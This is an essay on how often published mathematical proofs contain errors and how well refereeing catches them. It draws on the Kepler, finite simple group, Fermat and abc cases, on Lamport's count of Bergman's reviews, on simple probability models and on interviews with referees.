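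The *Annals* had reason to be careful, because its reviewers had found difficulties in an earlier proof of the Kepler conjecture. Wu-Yi Hsiang of the University of California, Berkeley, announced that proof in 1990 and submitted it to the journal. According to Lagarias, Hsiang did not resubmit the paper there but sent it to the *International Journal of Mathematics*, which received it in November 1992 and published a revised, 93-page version by the end of 1993. Lagarias calls this a rapid review for a paper of its length and complexity. Hales and three other mathematicians soon objected to specific claims and to some of the methods, and most experts do not accept the proof. Journals do not automatically share referees' objections, so an author can submit a paper elsewhere to new referees who may never hear of them.

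### The classification of finite simple groups

Twelve people were too few to check the Kepler proof completely. The classification of finite simple groups involved far more people, but for about twenty years its published proof had a gap that no referee had been asked to examine.

A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The classification theorem states that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups. About a hundred authors contributed to the proof, in several hundred articles. Estimates of its length range from 10,000 to 15,000 pages. Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was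 complete.

The proof was still missing one case. It sorts many simple groups by how many independent, commuting elements of the same odd prime order can be found in certain subgroups associated with the prime 2. If one of these subgroups contains three or more, general methods apply. If none contains more than two, the group is called "quasithin" and has too little structure for those methods to work. Geoffrey Mason had written a manuscript of about 800 pages on quasithin groups, but he never published it, and it did not cover everything the classification needed.

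Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually wrote a new proof instead of patching Mason's manuscript. It appeared in 2004 in two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. They found no new simple groups, so the classification theorem was true as announced, and so were the results that other mathematicians had built on it in the meantime. In Fallis's terminology, the quasithin case had been an untraversed gap. Aschbacher still wanted someone to write out the whole classification more carefully in case other gaps turned up. In 2008, Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled another gap, a much smaller one, concerning a case that the original proof had left out.

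No journal had sent referees a finished paper on the quasithin case, so the gap was not their mistake. Referees judged individual papers, while a few specialists who knew the whole plan had to check that several hundred papers together covered every possibility. Everybody else relied on their word. They also relied on other unpublished work. Hales describes how Richard Lyons predicted one of the sporadic groups in 1972 and Charles Sims proved a year later that it exists, in a long unpublished manuscript that depended on many specialized computer programs. Proofs without computers came only later.

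Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon began publishing a second, more unified proof in 1994. It will still take up thousands of pages, but the argument will be in one series of books that lists the earlier results it assumes.

### Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. In June 1993, Andrew Wiles presented a proof in lectures over three days in Cambridge. Two months into the checking, a reviewer asked Wiles a question that exposed a critical gap, according to Anthropic's announcement of a computer-checked proof of the theorem.

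Wiles submitted a manuscript of about 200 pages to *Inventiones Mathematicae*. In an unusual arrangement, Barry Mazur, the editor in charge, divided it among six referees. One of them, Nick Katz of Princeton, spent much of July and August going through his part line by line with Luc Illusie, a specialist in a neighbouring field. Whenever Katz did not understand a line, he e-mailed Wiles, sometimes more than once a day. Wiles usually answered within a day or so, and most of the questions turned out to be harmless.

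One of them remained unresolved. The manuscript required an upper bound on the size of a Selmer group, which measures how far certain solutions that exist locally fail to come from solutions over the rational numbers. Wiles obtained the bound from a construction known as an Euler system. Katz asked why the construction had all the properties the argument relied on. Wiles's first answers did not satisfy him, and it became clear that Wiles had not proved that the construction had those properties. In December 1993, Wiles told colleagues publicly that the calculation of the bound was incomplete.

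Much of the rest of the manuscript was unaffected, but without this step it did not prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Wiles tried to repair it for about a year, first alone and then with his former student Richard Taylor, and for most of 1994 nobody knew whether a repair was possible. Wiles was close to giving up when he saw that an approach he had abandoned earlier could replace the faulty one. The final proof appeared in May 1995 in two papers totaling 129 pages, one by Wiles and one by Taylor and Wiles. Calling the error repairable is generous, since the repair needed a new argument and a second paper.

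Katz's check succeeded because of his method as well as his expertise. Earlier in 1993, before the announcement, Wiles had gone through the same part of the argument in a graduate course at Princeton. Katz, his confidant, attended to look for mistakes, and by the end he thought the argument worked. During the lectures he had to keep up with Wiles, but when he checked the argument that summer, he could stop at any line until he understood it.

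Dividing the manuscript among six referees made this possible, since one person would have needed many months to read all 200 pages at that pace. Direct contact with Wiles also mattered. An anonymous referee who is unsure about twenty small points, and has to send every question through the editor, will probably work out some of them, give the author the benefit of the doubt on others, and put only a few in the report. Katz could ask Wiles about every such point, including the one that exposed the gap, which had looked no more serious than the rest.

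Few papers will ever get this much scrutiny. Six leading experts gave up part of their summer because the result was among the most famous in mathematics and so many people were waiting for it. Their check found one serious gap, but it doesn't show that there were no others. Most of our confidence in the final proof comes from other mathematicians later simplifying the argument, teaching it and extending its methods to further problems.

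### Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns pairs of whole numbers, a and b, with no common factor, and their sum c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c, called R, is usually much larger than c. For 4 + 7 = 11, R is 2 × 7 × 11 = 154. Occasionally R is smaller than c, as with 5 + 27 = 32, where R is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture limits how often c can exceed R by more than a narrow margin. It states that for any fixed number k greater than 1, only finitely many triples have c greater than R to the power k.

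In August 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers online, about 500 pages in total, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The papers introduced his inter-universal Teichmüller theory and relied on many of his earlier papers. Hardly anyone could follow the proof. Mochizuki seldom travelled, so mathematicians who wanted to question him in person generally had to go to Kyoto. Workshops in Oxford in 2015 and Kyoto in 2016 did not lead to general agreement.

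In March 2018, Peter Scholze of Bonn and Jakob Stix of Frankfurt spent most of a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then argued in a short report, *Why abc Is Still a Conjecture*, that the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper does not work and that no small change would fix it.

The corollary compares the sizes of two quantities that Mochizuki measures in separate copies of the same mathematical structures, each with its own copy of the number line. Comparing them requires deciding how a length on one line corresponds to a length on another. Scholze and Stix argued that these correspondences are inconsistent, as if someone changed pounds into euros, euros into yen and yen back into pounds, and ended up with four times the original sum. In their account, the discrepancies are the square numbers 1, 4, 9 and so on. Allowing a margin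 of error large enough to cover them makes the comparison consistent, but the resulting inequality is too weak to imply anything about the abc conjecture.

Mochizuki replied that Scholze and Stix had refuted a simplified argument of their own. He agreed that this argument fails, but said that it treats several copies of the same structure as one, while his proof depends on keeping the copies distinct and controlling what can pass between them. Scholze and Stix answered that identifying copies in this way is ordinary mathematical practice, and that nothing they had read or heard in Kyoto explained how keeping the copies distinct would change the outcome.

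The dispute centers on this point, and outsiders have no easy way to settle it. Simpson could show that Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem was false by using the sphere as a counterexample. Nobody has a counterexample to the abc conjecture, and many number theorists expect it to be true, so the argument is only about whether Mochizuki has proved it. Most specialists outside his circle who have taken a public position side with Scholze and Stix or say they cannot find a proof in the papers. This is reasonable even for someone who is unsure about the objection, because anyone who claims a proof should explain a disputed step in terms that other experts can check. A small group of mathematicians, several of them in Kyoto, say they have studied the theory in detail and found it correct.

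The journal *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* accepted the papers in 2020 and published them, at about 700 pages, in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor and works at the institute that runs it, but he took no part in handling his own papers. The journal has not published the referees' reports, so we do not know how many referees there were or how they dealt with Corollary 3.12. Scholze repeated the objection in a review of the published papers for the database zbMATH.

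Later attempts to end the disagreement have failed. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona argued that Mochizuki's proof was incomplete and claimed to be able to complete it. Mochizuki rejected Joshi's work in 2024, and Scholze did not accept it either. In 2025, Mochizuki wrote in favour of translating his theory into Lean. As of late 2026, the dispute appears unresolved. The papers remain in a refereed journal, although most of the field does not accept that they prove the conjecture.

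### The four cases compared

| Proof | Length | Checkers | Contact with the author | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture, 1998 | About 250 pages and more than 187,000 lines of code | Panel of twelve | Through the editor; no record of daily exchanges | No error found, but no full certification; published after nearly eight years; gap found and filled later |
| Finite simple groups, early 1980s | 10,000 to 15,000 pages | Separate referees for several hundred papers; none for the missing case | Varied from paper to paper | Large gap closed after about 20 years; theorem true |
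| Fermat's Last Theorem, 1993 | About 200 pages | Six, each with one part | Daily e-mails | Gap found in about two months; new proof published in 1995 |
| abc conjecture, 2012 | About 500 pages, or 700 in print | Number of referees unknown; Scholze and Stix independently | A week of meetings for Scholze and Stix; unknown for the referees | Published in 2021; most specialists do not accept the proof |

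The number of pages alone explains little about how hard a proof is to check. Wiles's manuscript was nearly as long as the written part of Hales's Kepler proof but was far easier to check. According to the online mathematics magazine *Plus*, the mathematician Ian Stewart likened Wiles's proof to *War and Peace* and Hales's to a telephone directory. An attentive reader of a novel may notice an event that contradicts an earlier chapter, but a wrong number in a directory looks just like a right one and can be found only by checking every entry.

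Access to the author helps only if both sides can agree on what the author still has to show. Once Katz had put his question to Wiles precisely, Wiles knew which properties he had to prove and accepted that he had not proved them. Scholze and Stix met Mochizuki in person, but they could not agree with him on whether their simplified version was still his argument.

Dividing the work allowed Wiles's referees to read slowly, and the Kepler referees might have got further if each had taken responsibility for one part of the code. But dividing the work can also leave gaps, as it did among the specialists on finite simple groups, where nobody had finished the quasithin case. When several referees each approve a part of a proof, somebody still has to check that the parts cover the whole.

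## How common errors are and what length does to the risk

Measuring how often published proofs are wrong requires reading many papers carefully, including papers that nobody suspects. The closest thing to such a study is the reviewing done by George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote 84 reviews for *Mathematical Reviews*, which describes papers after journals have published them. Few of its reviewers read the papers closely, but Bergman did, and he often found errors that referees had missed.

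### Errors in 84 reviewed papers

In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) used these reviews to count errors. He defines an error as an incorrect statement in a proof or result that the author believed to be correct, and he tried to leave out misprints and easily corrected mistakes. He went through 51 reviews in the 1990s and returned to the full set about 25 years later. The middle row of the table is the difference between his two counts.

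| Reviews | Papers with an error | Papers with a false theorem |
|---|---|---|
| First 51 | 17 (33%) | 8 (16%) |
| Next 33 | 11 (33%) | 3 (9%) |
| All 84 | 28 (33%) | 11 (13%) |

It is easy to confuse incorrect proofs with incorrect theorems. For about ten years, Lamport told audiences that a third of refereed papers contain incorrect theorems. He withdrew the claim and apologised in *Errors in Proofs* (2019), because that third includes papers in which only the proof was wrong.

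If the 84 papers were a random sample of the literature, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 24 to 44 per cent for the share of papers with an error, and about 7 to 22 per cent for the share with a false theorem. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in 95 per cent of samples.

The intervals account only for sampling error, so the real uncertainty is larger. Lamport calls the selection non-random. All the papers were in Bergman's area of expertise, and he specialises in ring theory, a branch of algebra. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should be very different, but he knows of no data from them. The count omits any errors Bergman overlooked. Lamport also had to judge from a review what the author believed, which determines whether a wrong statement was an error or a misprint.

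Lamport reached the same total of 17 twice, 25 years apart, and takes some comfort from that. But he could not decide whether one review reported a serious error, and he classified it so that the second total would match the first. This makes the agreement weaker evidence than it seems. He invites others to classify the reviews independently.

The papers also depend on one another. Two of the eight false theorems in the first 51 papers were false because they relied on results in two other papers that Bergman had found to be wrong. Brent also traced an error in a claimed proof to a false formula in an earlier paper. Two more of the 51 papers, which Lamport had counted as free of errors, only corrected mistakes that Bergman had reported in earlier reviews. Leaving these two out hardly changes the rate, but linked papers provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones, and the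 intervals don't account for this.

People also quote a more dramatic figure, based on hearsay, that half of all mathematics papers are flawed. Greiffenhagen quotes the mathematician Philip Davis, who wrote in 1972 that a past editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had once told him this, "somewhat in jest". Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, attribute the figure to Davis without mentioning the jest. A reader's comment on a blog post, *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs?* (2013), gives another version, which passed from an unnamed editor to a 1983 book by Gila Hanna and then to a 1990 article by Michael de Villiers. In that version, half the proofs were incomplete or contained errors, but the theorems were "essentially true". Neither version specifies which papers the editor meant or what counted as a flaw.

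### Why published corrections are a poor measure

In 2013, Joseph Grcar counted the corrections that mathematics journals publish. According to Frans and Kosolosky, he found significantly lower correction rates in mathematics than in other fields. They doubt that this is because mathematicians make fewer mistakes. Mathematicians may not look for errors in refereed papers because they believe there are none, and Grcar pointed out that mathematics journals seldom have policies that invite corrections.

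Medical Xpress' *Errata frequently seen in medical literature* (2014) describes a study in which medical journals published 4.2 errata reports per 100 articles. About a quarter of the corrected articles had a major error, one that materially altered the interpretation of the data, so journals corrected major errors in about one article per 100. If a third of mathematics papers were faulty, as in Bergman's reviews, seven out of eight faulty papers would have no correction even if journals corrected as many as 4.2 per cent of all papers, always for a serious error.

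A gap of that size would not be surprising. Before a journal can print a correction, someone has to notice the error and tell the author or editor, who then has to act on it. If only half of the errors get through each of these three steps, one in eight leads to a correction.

Many errors probably go unnoticed because few people read the paper closely. *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs?* compares the known errors in a complicated proof of an uninteresting result to the known errors in a program that nobody has ever run. *bla bla bla peer review bla bla bla* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, describes a similar difficulty with the medical journal *The Lancet*. Two fatally flawed papers a year would be a failure rate of only 0.1 per cent by its estimate, but its author knew about bad papers mainly because people sent them to him. He thought the only way to find the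 true rate would be to carefully review a random sample of papers, which nobody seems to have done for mathematics.

Reporting an error also takes effort. The AMS's *Policy on Making Changes to Articles after Publication* rules out changes to an article once it is online, so an author who wants to correct a critical error has to submit a separate errata article. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once listed four substantive errors from his published papers in a blog post instead. He explained in a later post, *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, that this was easier than submitting separate errata and reached more people. None of the four errors affected the main message of a paper. Grcar reported that some journals privately advise authors to post corrections on personal websites, where a count of published errata will not include them.

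Cain (2007), in *Reliable Research Literature*, a letter to the *Notices* of the AMS, accused some editors of doing nothing about serious errors or even obstructing corrections, but a short letter is weak evidence of how common this is. Frans and Kosolosky describe one case, in which a mathematician named Hill sent the *Notices* counterexamples to claims in an article it had published in 2006. By his account, the editors printed a correction that omitted many of the flaws and introduced a new error, although he had already given them a counterexample to the new claim. More than two years later he was still trying to publish his counterexamples, and the original errors had spread to research articles and a book.

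Retractions are an even poorer guide to honest mistakes. American Scientist's *Retraction Reactions* (2025) attributes most retractions in science as a whole to misconduct. The resulting stigma makes researchers and publishers wary of retracting papers even for honest errors. A retraction rate therefore depends on how much fraud there is and how willing people are to admit mistakes, as well as on how many proofs are wrong.

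### How the risk grows with length

If mathematicians can make mistakes, a proof's authenticity becomes "only probabilistic", as an introduction to Davis (1972) puts it. A simple model relates the probability to the proof's length. Suppose that each step has the same chance, e, of containing an error that neither the author nor the referee catches, and that an error in one step makes errors elsewhere neither more nor less likely. One step is then sound with probability 1 − e, two steps with probability (1 − e)², and all n steps of a proof with probability

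> (1 − e)ⁿ

| Chance of an uncaught error per step | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

With one uncaught error per 1,000 steps, a 500-step proof is more likely than not to be sound, while a 2,000-step proof probably contains an error. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) traces this argument to David Hume and puts the length beyond which a proof probably contains an error at about 700 steps.

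Nobody has measured e, the error rate per step, and its value depends on what counts as a step. If a typical paper has 400 steps, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce a fault in about a third of papers, as in Bergman's reviews. If we divide the same papers into 4,000 steps each, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the same result. However finely we divide the steps, if a proof has a 61 per cent chance of being sound, one four times as long has a chance equal to the fourth power of that, or 14 per cent. To have the same chance as the shorter proof, the longer one would need about a quarter of the error rate.

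It is unrealistic to assume that errors are independent, because they often have a common cause, such as a misunderstood definition that the author uses repeatedly. For a given average number of errors, this clustering leaves more proofs with no errors at all. A proof of 2,000 steps with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has two wrong steps on average. If every misunderstanding produces ten wrong steps, there is on average only one misunderstanding for every five proofs. About 82 per cent of proofs would then have no errors, compared with 14 per cent if errors were independent.

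Fatigue has the opposite effect. A referee who spends ten hours on a paper has half an hour per page if it is 20 pages long, but only six minutes per page if it is 100 pages long. Referees presumably spend longer on longer papers, but unless their time grows in proportion, e increases with length and the risk grows faster than in the table.

Errors in the papers a proof relies on add to the risk. Suppose a proof relies on ten published papers, each with a 13 per cent chance of containing a false theorem, the rate in Bergman's reviews. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten papers are free of false theorems is only about a quarter. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for results that many people have used and tested. The assumption of independence fails here too, since all ten papers might rely on the same faulty lemma.

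### What another checker adds

How many more errors extra checkers find depends on whether they tend to miss the same ones. Suppose two checkers each catch 70 per cent of the errors. If they work independently and every error is equally easy to find, the second catches 70 per cent of what the first missed, leaving 9 per cent of all errors undetected. If they miss exactly the same errors, the second finds nothing new and 30 per cent remain undetected.

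Real checkers probably fall between these extremes, because some errors are hard for everybody. Suppose three-quarters of the errors are easy and each checker catches 90 per cent of them, while the rest are hard and each checker catches only 10 per cent. Each checker still catches 70 per cent overall. The table gives the share of errors that all the checkers miss.

| Number of checkers | Independent, all errors equally hard | Some errors hard for everyone | Identical blind spots |
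|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 18% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% | 30% |

In the middle column, the second checker finds nearly all the remaining easy errors. After that, extra checkers with the same strengths add little.

Many mathematicians want to hear from several experts before they rely on a theorem whose proof they have not checked themselves. Andersen, Andersen and Sørensen (2020), in *The role of testimony in mathematics*, argue that this is sensible because experts with different background knowledge and preferences validate a proof in different ways, so each one who finds no error makes it less likely that a substantial error remains. Their argument is a good reason to reject the last column of the table, but we cannot tell from it how close real experts come to the first. Several groups studied Voevodsky's 1993 paper without noticing the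 false lemma, and if he was right that they trusted him too much, they missed it for the same reason. An editor who wants two useful opinions should therefore choose people who will read differently. One might check the proof line by line while the other tries the theorem on unusual examples.

We can also estimate how much a clean report should reassure a reader. Suppose a third of papers contain an error, and a checker catches it 70 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. Of 300 papers, 100 are faulty, and the checker passes 30 of these along with the 200 sound ones. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a paper is faulty from 33 per cent to 13 per cent (30 in 230). A second clean report, from an independent checker, lowers it to about 4 per cent, or to between 9 and 10 per cent if some errors are hard for everyone to catch, as in the table's middle column.

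The overlap between two checkers' lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Suppose one checker finds 12 errors and another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second checker found 6 of the first checker's 12, or half. If her 10 errors are also half of all the errors, the total is about 20. Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain.

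> estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. Five shared errors would imply a total of 24, and seven would imply about 17. The two checkers must also agree on what counts as an error, which experts do not always do.

Shared blind spots are more dangerous, because they make the estimate too low. Suppose a proof has 100 errors and is read by the two checkers from the middle column above. Each finds 70, and on average they have 61 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 80. Together they have found 79 different errors, so they would conclude that about one remains, when 21 do. The method fails in the opposite direction if the checkers divide the proof between them, as Wiles's referees did, because their lists have nothing in common and the formula gives no estimate.

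### Why theorems often survive faulty proofs

Bergman found errors in 28 papers, and in 17 of them he reported no false theorem. Gwern suggests in *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* that faulty proofs of true theorems may be the most common kind of error. Some of these cases reflect a change in standards. David Hilbert found gaps in Euclid's proofs that nobody had noticed, although the theorems were true. Hilbert expected a proof to work within a formal system, which Euclid did not.

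Famous examples exaggerate how often theorems with faulty proofs turn out to be true. In *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, a mailing-list exchange, one participant observed that the four-colour theorem, the hard Lefschetz theorem and Dehn's lemma had all had faulty proofs but turned out to be true. He had never seen mathematicians build on a false theorem with disastrous results. Another participant called this a selection effect, because people forget false proofs of false statements. A third replied that whole schools of mathematics had started out rigorous, slowly acquired bad habits and ended up publishing obvious falsehoods. Bergman's reviews support the objectors to some extent, since two of the papers had false theorems because of false results elsewhere, although the consequences were hardly disastrous.

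Still, a theorem may be true even when its proof is wrong, because mathematicians usually have evidence for a statement before they try to prove it. A comment on *What is the error rate for published mathematical proofs?* quotes George Pólya, who describes checking a theorem in several particular cases and gaining the confidence to attempt a difficult proof. If nine out of ten statements that pass such tests are true, most faulty proofs will have true conclusions. The same confidence can also hide errors, because readers who already believe a theorem have less reason to check its proof carefully.

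The structure of a proof also matters. The mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes "local" errors from "global" ones. A local error affects one part of the argument, and the author can often replace that part without changing the rest. The false lemma in Voevodsky's 1993 paper was local because a weaker lemma was enough for all the applications. A global error affects the strategy of the whole proof, so correcting one line does not help. In *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience*, DeDeo (2023) reports learning from mathematicians that later results start to become "too easy" to obtain after an error, a warning sign that a reader can notice without having found the faulty step.

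A theorem can also have more than one argument behind it. Consider two chains of 100 steps, each step with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. If the theorem needs both chains, it loses its support whenever either fails, which happens 18 per cent of the time. If either chain is enough, both have to fail, and the probability falls to about 0.9 per cent. Viteri and DeDeo give the general formulas for chains of k steps with error rate ε:

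> both chains needed: 1 − (1 − ε)²ᵏ
>
> either chain enough: (1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ)²

They use this idea to explain how mathematicians can be confident in long proofs. Their model treats a proof as a network of claims, each of which a simulated reader believes or doubts at any given moment. A claim the reader believes lends support to whatever follows from it, and a plausible consequence also makes the claim behind it more credible. The reader starts out slightly inclined to believe every claim and keeps revising each belief in response to the neighbouring claims. The degree of belief in a claim is the share of the time that the reader believes it.

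Viteri and DeDeo applied the model to 48 proofs written in Rocq and to four texts by human authors: Euclid's geometry, the *Conics* of Apollonius, Spinoza's *Ethics* and Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Below an error rate of very roughly one in ten per step, belief jumped abruptly from uncertainty to near certainty. At an error rate of one in a hundred, belief in most of the theorems was above 99 per cent. For the four-colour theorem, whose network had 12,407 claims, it was 98.9 per cent, although a single chain of that length would be almost certain to fail. The number of paths between claims had grown fast enough to make up for the weakness of each one.

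Wiles's proof reached only 94 per cent. Viteri and DeDeo attribute this partly to writers not mentioning a common lemma every time the argument uses it, which leaves the network with fewer paths. They also found that the proofs divide into modules, groups of claims linked more closely to each other than to the rest. A reader can become confident in one module while still doubting another. DeDeo thinks this structure helps make sense of Tao's distinction.

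In this model, too much trust in the theorem can lower the reader's final confidence, because claims that get their support mostly from the theorem stop reinforcing one another.

The model describes how people come to believe a proof, and they can come to believe a wrong one the same way. Viteri and DeDeo point out that an argument with a logical error may still have many reasonable consequences, which could lead mathematicians to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". Fatal errors may leave a recognisable mark on the network and prevent the jump in belief, but testing this would require a collection of invalid proofs, and they had only accepted ones. We do not know whether the simulated reader would be less confident in Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem than in a correct one.

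## What referees and editors say they do

Nobody seems to have measured what share of errors referees catch in submitted papers. But several researchers have asked editors and referees how they work, and one of them also collected referees' reports.

### A questionnaire for editors

In March 2009, Geist and colleagues sent a short questionnaire to 27 editors, nine each from journals they rated as top, middle and lower level. Thirteen replied. They scored four of a referee's tasks from 1 to 5, with averages of 4.7 for novelty, 4.5 for correctness, 4.3 for interest and 3.5 for good writing. Eleven also said how much a referee should check. Six wanted the referee to check every proof in detail, five were content with some of the proofs, and nobody chose the option of checking none. One of the six added that, realistically, they were happy to find a referee who checked some.

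The other answers varied more. Editors expected a referee to spend between 5 and 80 hours checking correctness, and many refused to name a figure because it depends so much on the paper. On average they estimated that 52 per cent of referees check correctness well. Greiffenhagen summarises this as half of the editors being satisfied, which is a different claim. The estimate was 61 per cent at top journals and 42.5 per cent at middle-level ones, but each group had at most four editors, so the difference means little.

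If only about half of referees check well, refereed papers differ greatly in how well they have been checked. Suppose the careful half catch nine errors in ten, the others catch one in ten, and a third of submitted papers contain an error. About 5 per cent of the papers that careful referees pass are then faulty, compared with 31 per cent of those that the others pass. Readers cannot tell which kind of referee a paper had, so for them any paper that passed has a 20 per cent chance of being faulty.

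Publishing referees' reports would help readers to tell what referees did, but editors were less favourable than other respondents towards open review in a worldwide survey of mathematicians, according to an LSE blog post (2016). Open review usually means publishing reports or naming referees. The survey was anonymous, and Neylon, Roberts and Wilson warn in *Results of a Worldwide Survey of Mathematicians on Journal Reform* that it cannot represent mathematicians in general, although 86 per cent of respondents had refereed a paper in the previous three years.

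Geist and colleagues also looked for evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of referees, namely how often two referees of the same paper agree. Mathematics journals rarely use two, so they took data from one mathematics conference and seven conferences in theoretical computer science, where the main results are also theorems. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

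A kappa of 0 means that the referees agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. Kappa was 0.78 for the mathematics conference and between 0.20 and 0.56 for the computer science conferences. It averaged 0.13 across two neuroscience journals and two information science conferences.

Geist and colleagues took this as a sign, but not proof, that refereeing is more objective in deductive fields. It is weak evidence that referees find errors, because a recommendation also depends on whether the referee finds the result interesting. Two referees with identical tastes would have a kappa of 1 even if neither read the proofs. Kappa can also be low when referees catch every fatal flaw. Suppose one paper in ten has such a flaw, both referees always spot it, and each accepts half of the other papers on the basis of unrelated tastes. They would agree on 55 per cent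 of papers, compared with 50.5 per cent expected by chance, so kappa would be only 0.09.

### How a referee goes through a paper

The fullest account of how referees check proofs comes from Greiffenhagen's interviews and the reports he collected. Many of the editors, who also referee, began by saying that they do not read the paper line by line. They first look for the outline of the argument, and then for the few places where the author has to overcome the real difficulty. On a well-known problem, an expert may know in advance where those places are. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, because they had already thought about the problem and knew that the crucial step had to come there.

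Referees who go straight to the hardest part of a proof can quickly discover that it never gets past the main obstacle, but they give the surrounding pages much less attention. One interviewee had recently refereed a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent, and simply believed the second because it was plausible. Referees who read this way can easily miss an error in a part that looks routine. Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem failed in a simple case, so a referee who went straight to the difficult cases might have found nothing wrong.

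Referees also ask whether the result fits what they already know. Andersen interviewed seven mathematicians for a 2017 study and found, according to Greiffenhagen, that referees typically make this comparison and check in detail only what looks surprising or suspicious. Some of Greiffenhagen's own interviewees become wary when a theorem seems too strong, or when the author's techniques seem too weak to prove it. This comparison can expose a false theorem before anyone finds the wrong step. But it can miss a theorem that fails only in unfamiliar cases, as Roos's did, and it does not help when the theorem is true but the proof is wrong, as with Kempe's.

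A sudden drop in the level of detail can also raise suspicion. One interviewee said that every word from there on needs checking. This catches authors who hurry over a step, but an author who doesn't know a step is wrong may write it as carefully as the rest. None of Greiffenhagen's interviewees thought that authors leave doubtful steps vague on purpose.

One editor prefers younger referees, saying that older ones tend to skip the printed proof of a lemma once they can see how to prove it themselves. This is a good way to check that the lemma is true, since they are unlikely to find a proof of a false one, but it misses a wrong proof of a true lemma. Such an error does no harm to the theorem but may mislead someone who uses the method elsewhere.

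Referees seldom find an outright mistake. Far more often they reach a step they cannot follow, report it as a gap, and ask the author to explain. The referee may not know whether the author has made an error, left out too much, or written something that other specialists would find obvious. One referee wrote in a second report that they no longer knew why they had objected to the proof the first time. When the author does have to fill a gap, the changes often affect other parts of the paper and can create new problems there. Some referees lose patience after two or three rounds, and one editor had a "three strikes" rule.

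Katz exposed the gap in Wiles's first proof by asking questions of this kind. Such questions work only where the referee notices that something is unclear, so they miss any false step that both the author and the referee find obvious. They can also fail to locate an error that the referee suspects. One interviewee and a colleague spent several weeks on a paper that neither of them believed, and they still could not say where it went wrong.

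When referees find an apparent error, they have to decide how generously to read it. Washington University in St. Louis' *The Psychology of Peer Review* (2025) advises them to consider whether the authors only stated something imprecisely or left out an assumption, and to suggest a small correction instead of rejecting the paper. This is often fair, since many errors can be fixed. But the published version has to state any missing assumption. If the referee only fills it in mentally, later readers will apply the theorem in cases where it fails.

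Referees differ in how much of this they do. Weber and Mejia-Ramos interviewed nine research mathematicians about reading published proofs in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2011), then tested their findings in an online survey of 118 mathematicians at leading American departments, *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (2014). Part of the survey dealt with refereeing. Greiffenhagen, who gives the number of participants as 54, says that some checked every detail while others trusted certain authors. The 54 were probably those who had refereed, since Dreher and Heinze, in *Mathematicians' criteria for accepting theorems and proofs* (2018), say that more than half of the participants never had.

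People may also describe their own reading wrongly. In the survey, 92 per cent agreed that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) recorded the eye movements of ten mathematicians and found that none of them did so, although they were reading to understand a paper, not to referee it. Interviews are a good source for what referees think they ought to look at and what makes them suspicious, but not for how many errors they miss, because referees do not know about those errors.

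### The author's record and the referee's responsibility

Many referees adjust their checking to the author's reputation. One editor told Geist and colleagues that almost nothing needs checking if the author is well known or a seminar has already gone through the results. The same editor insisted on a full check when a little-known author had good results. An editor whom Greiffenhagen interviewed thought that refereeing would break down if every paper were held to the same standard as a new PhD's.

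Greiffenhagen found that referees trust authors in the areas where they have published sound work, and look harder when the same authors move into a new area. The person giving the quick opinion may also warn the editor that an author has had "correctness issues" before. In one opinion Greiffenhagen collected, the writer warned that a proposed referee's own papers often lacked sufficient detail.

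Checking newcomers' papers more closely is a sensible use of limited time. Suppose one in twenty papers by established authors contains an error and one in three by newcomers does. An hour spent on a newcomer's paper is then much more likely to turn up a mistake. But established authors' errors probably do more damage, because more people build on their work. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees said the hardest case is a paper by a very good mathematician on a difficult, technical subject, where everyone believes the statements but the proof is wrong in a deep and subtle way.

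Reputation can also change how referees interpret their own confusion. Geist and colleagues quote a mathematician, interviewed by Eva Müller-Hill for another study, who described refereeing 50 pages by someone famous. A step seems plausible, but the referee is not sure of it and wonders whether the problem is their own lack of knowledge. With little time, the referee tends to believe the step and to reason that the author, who is publishing it, is responsible for it. Referees find gaps by asking about steps they do not understand, and they may be least willing to ask when the author is eminent.

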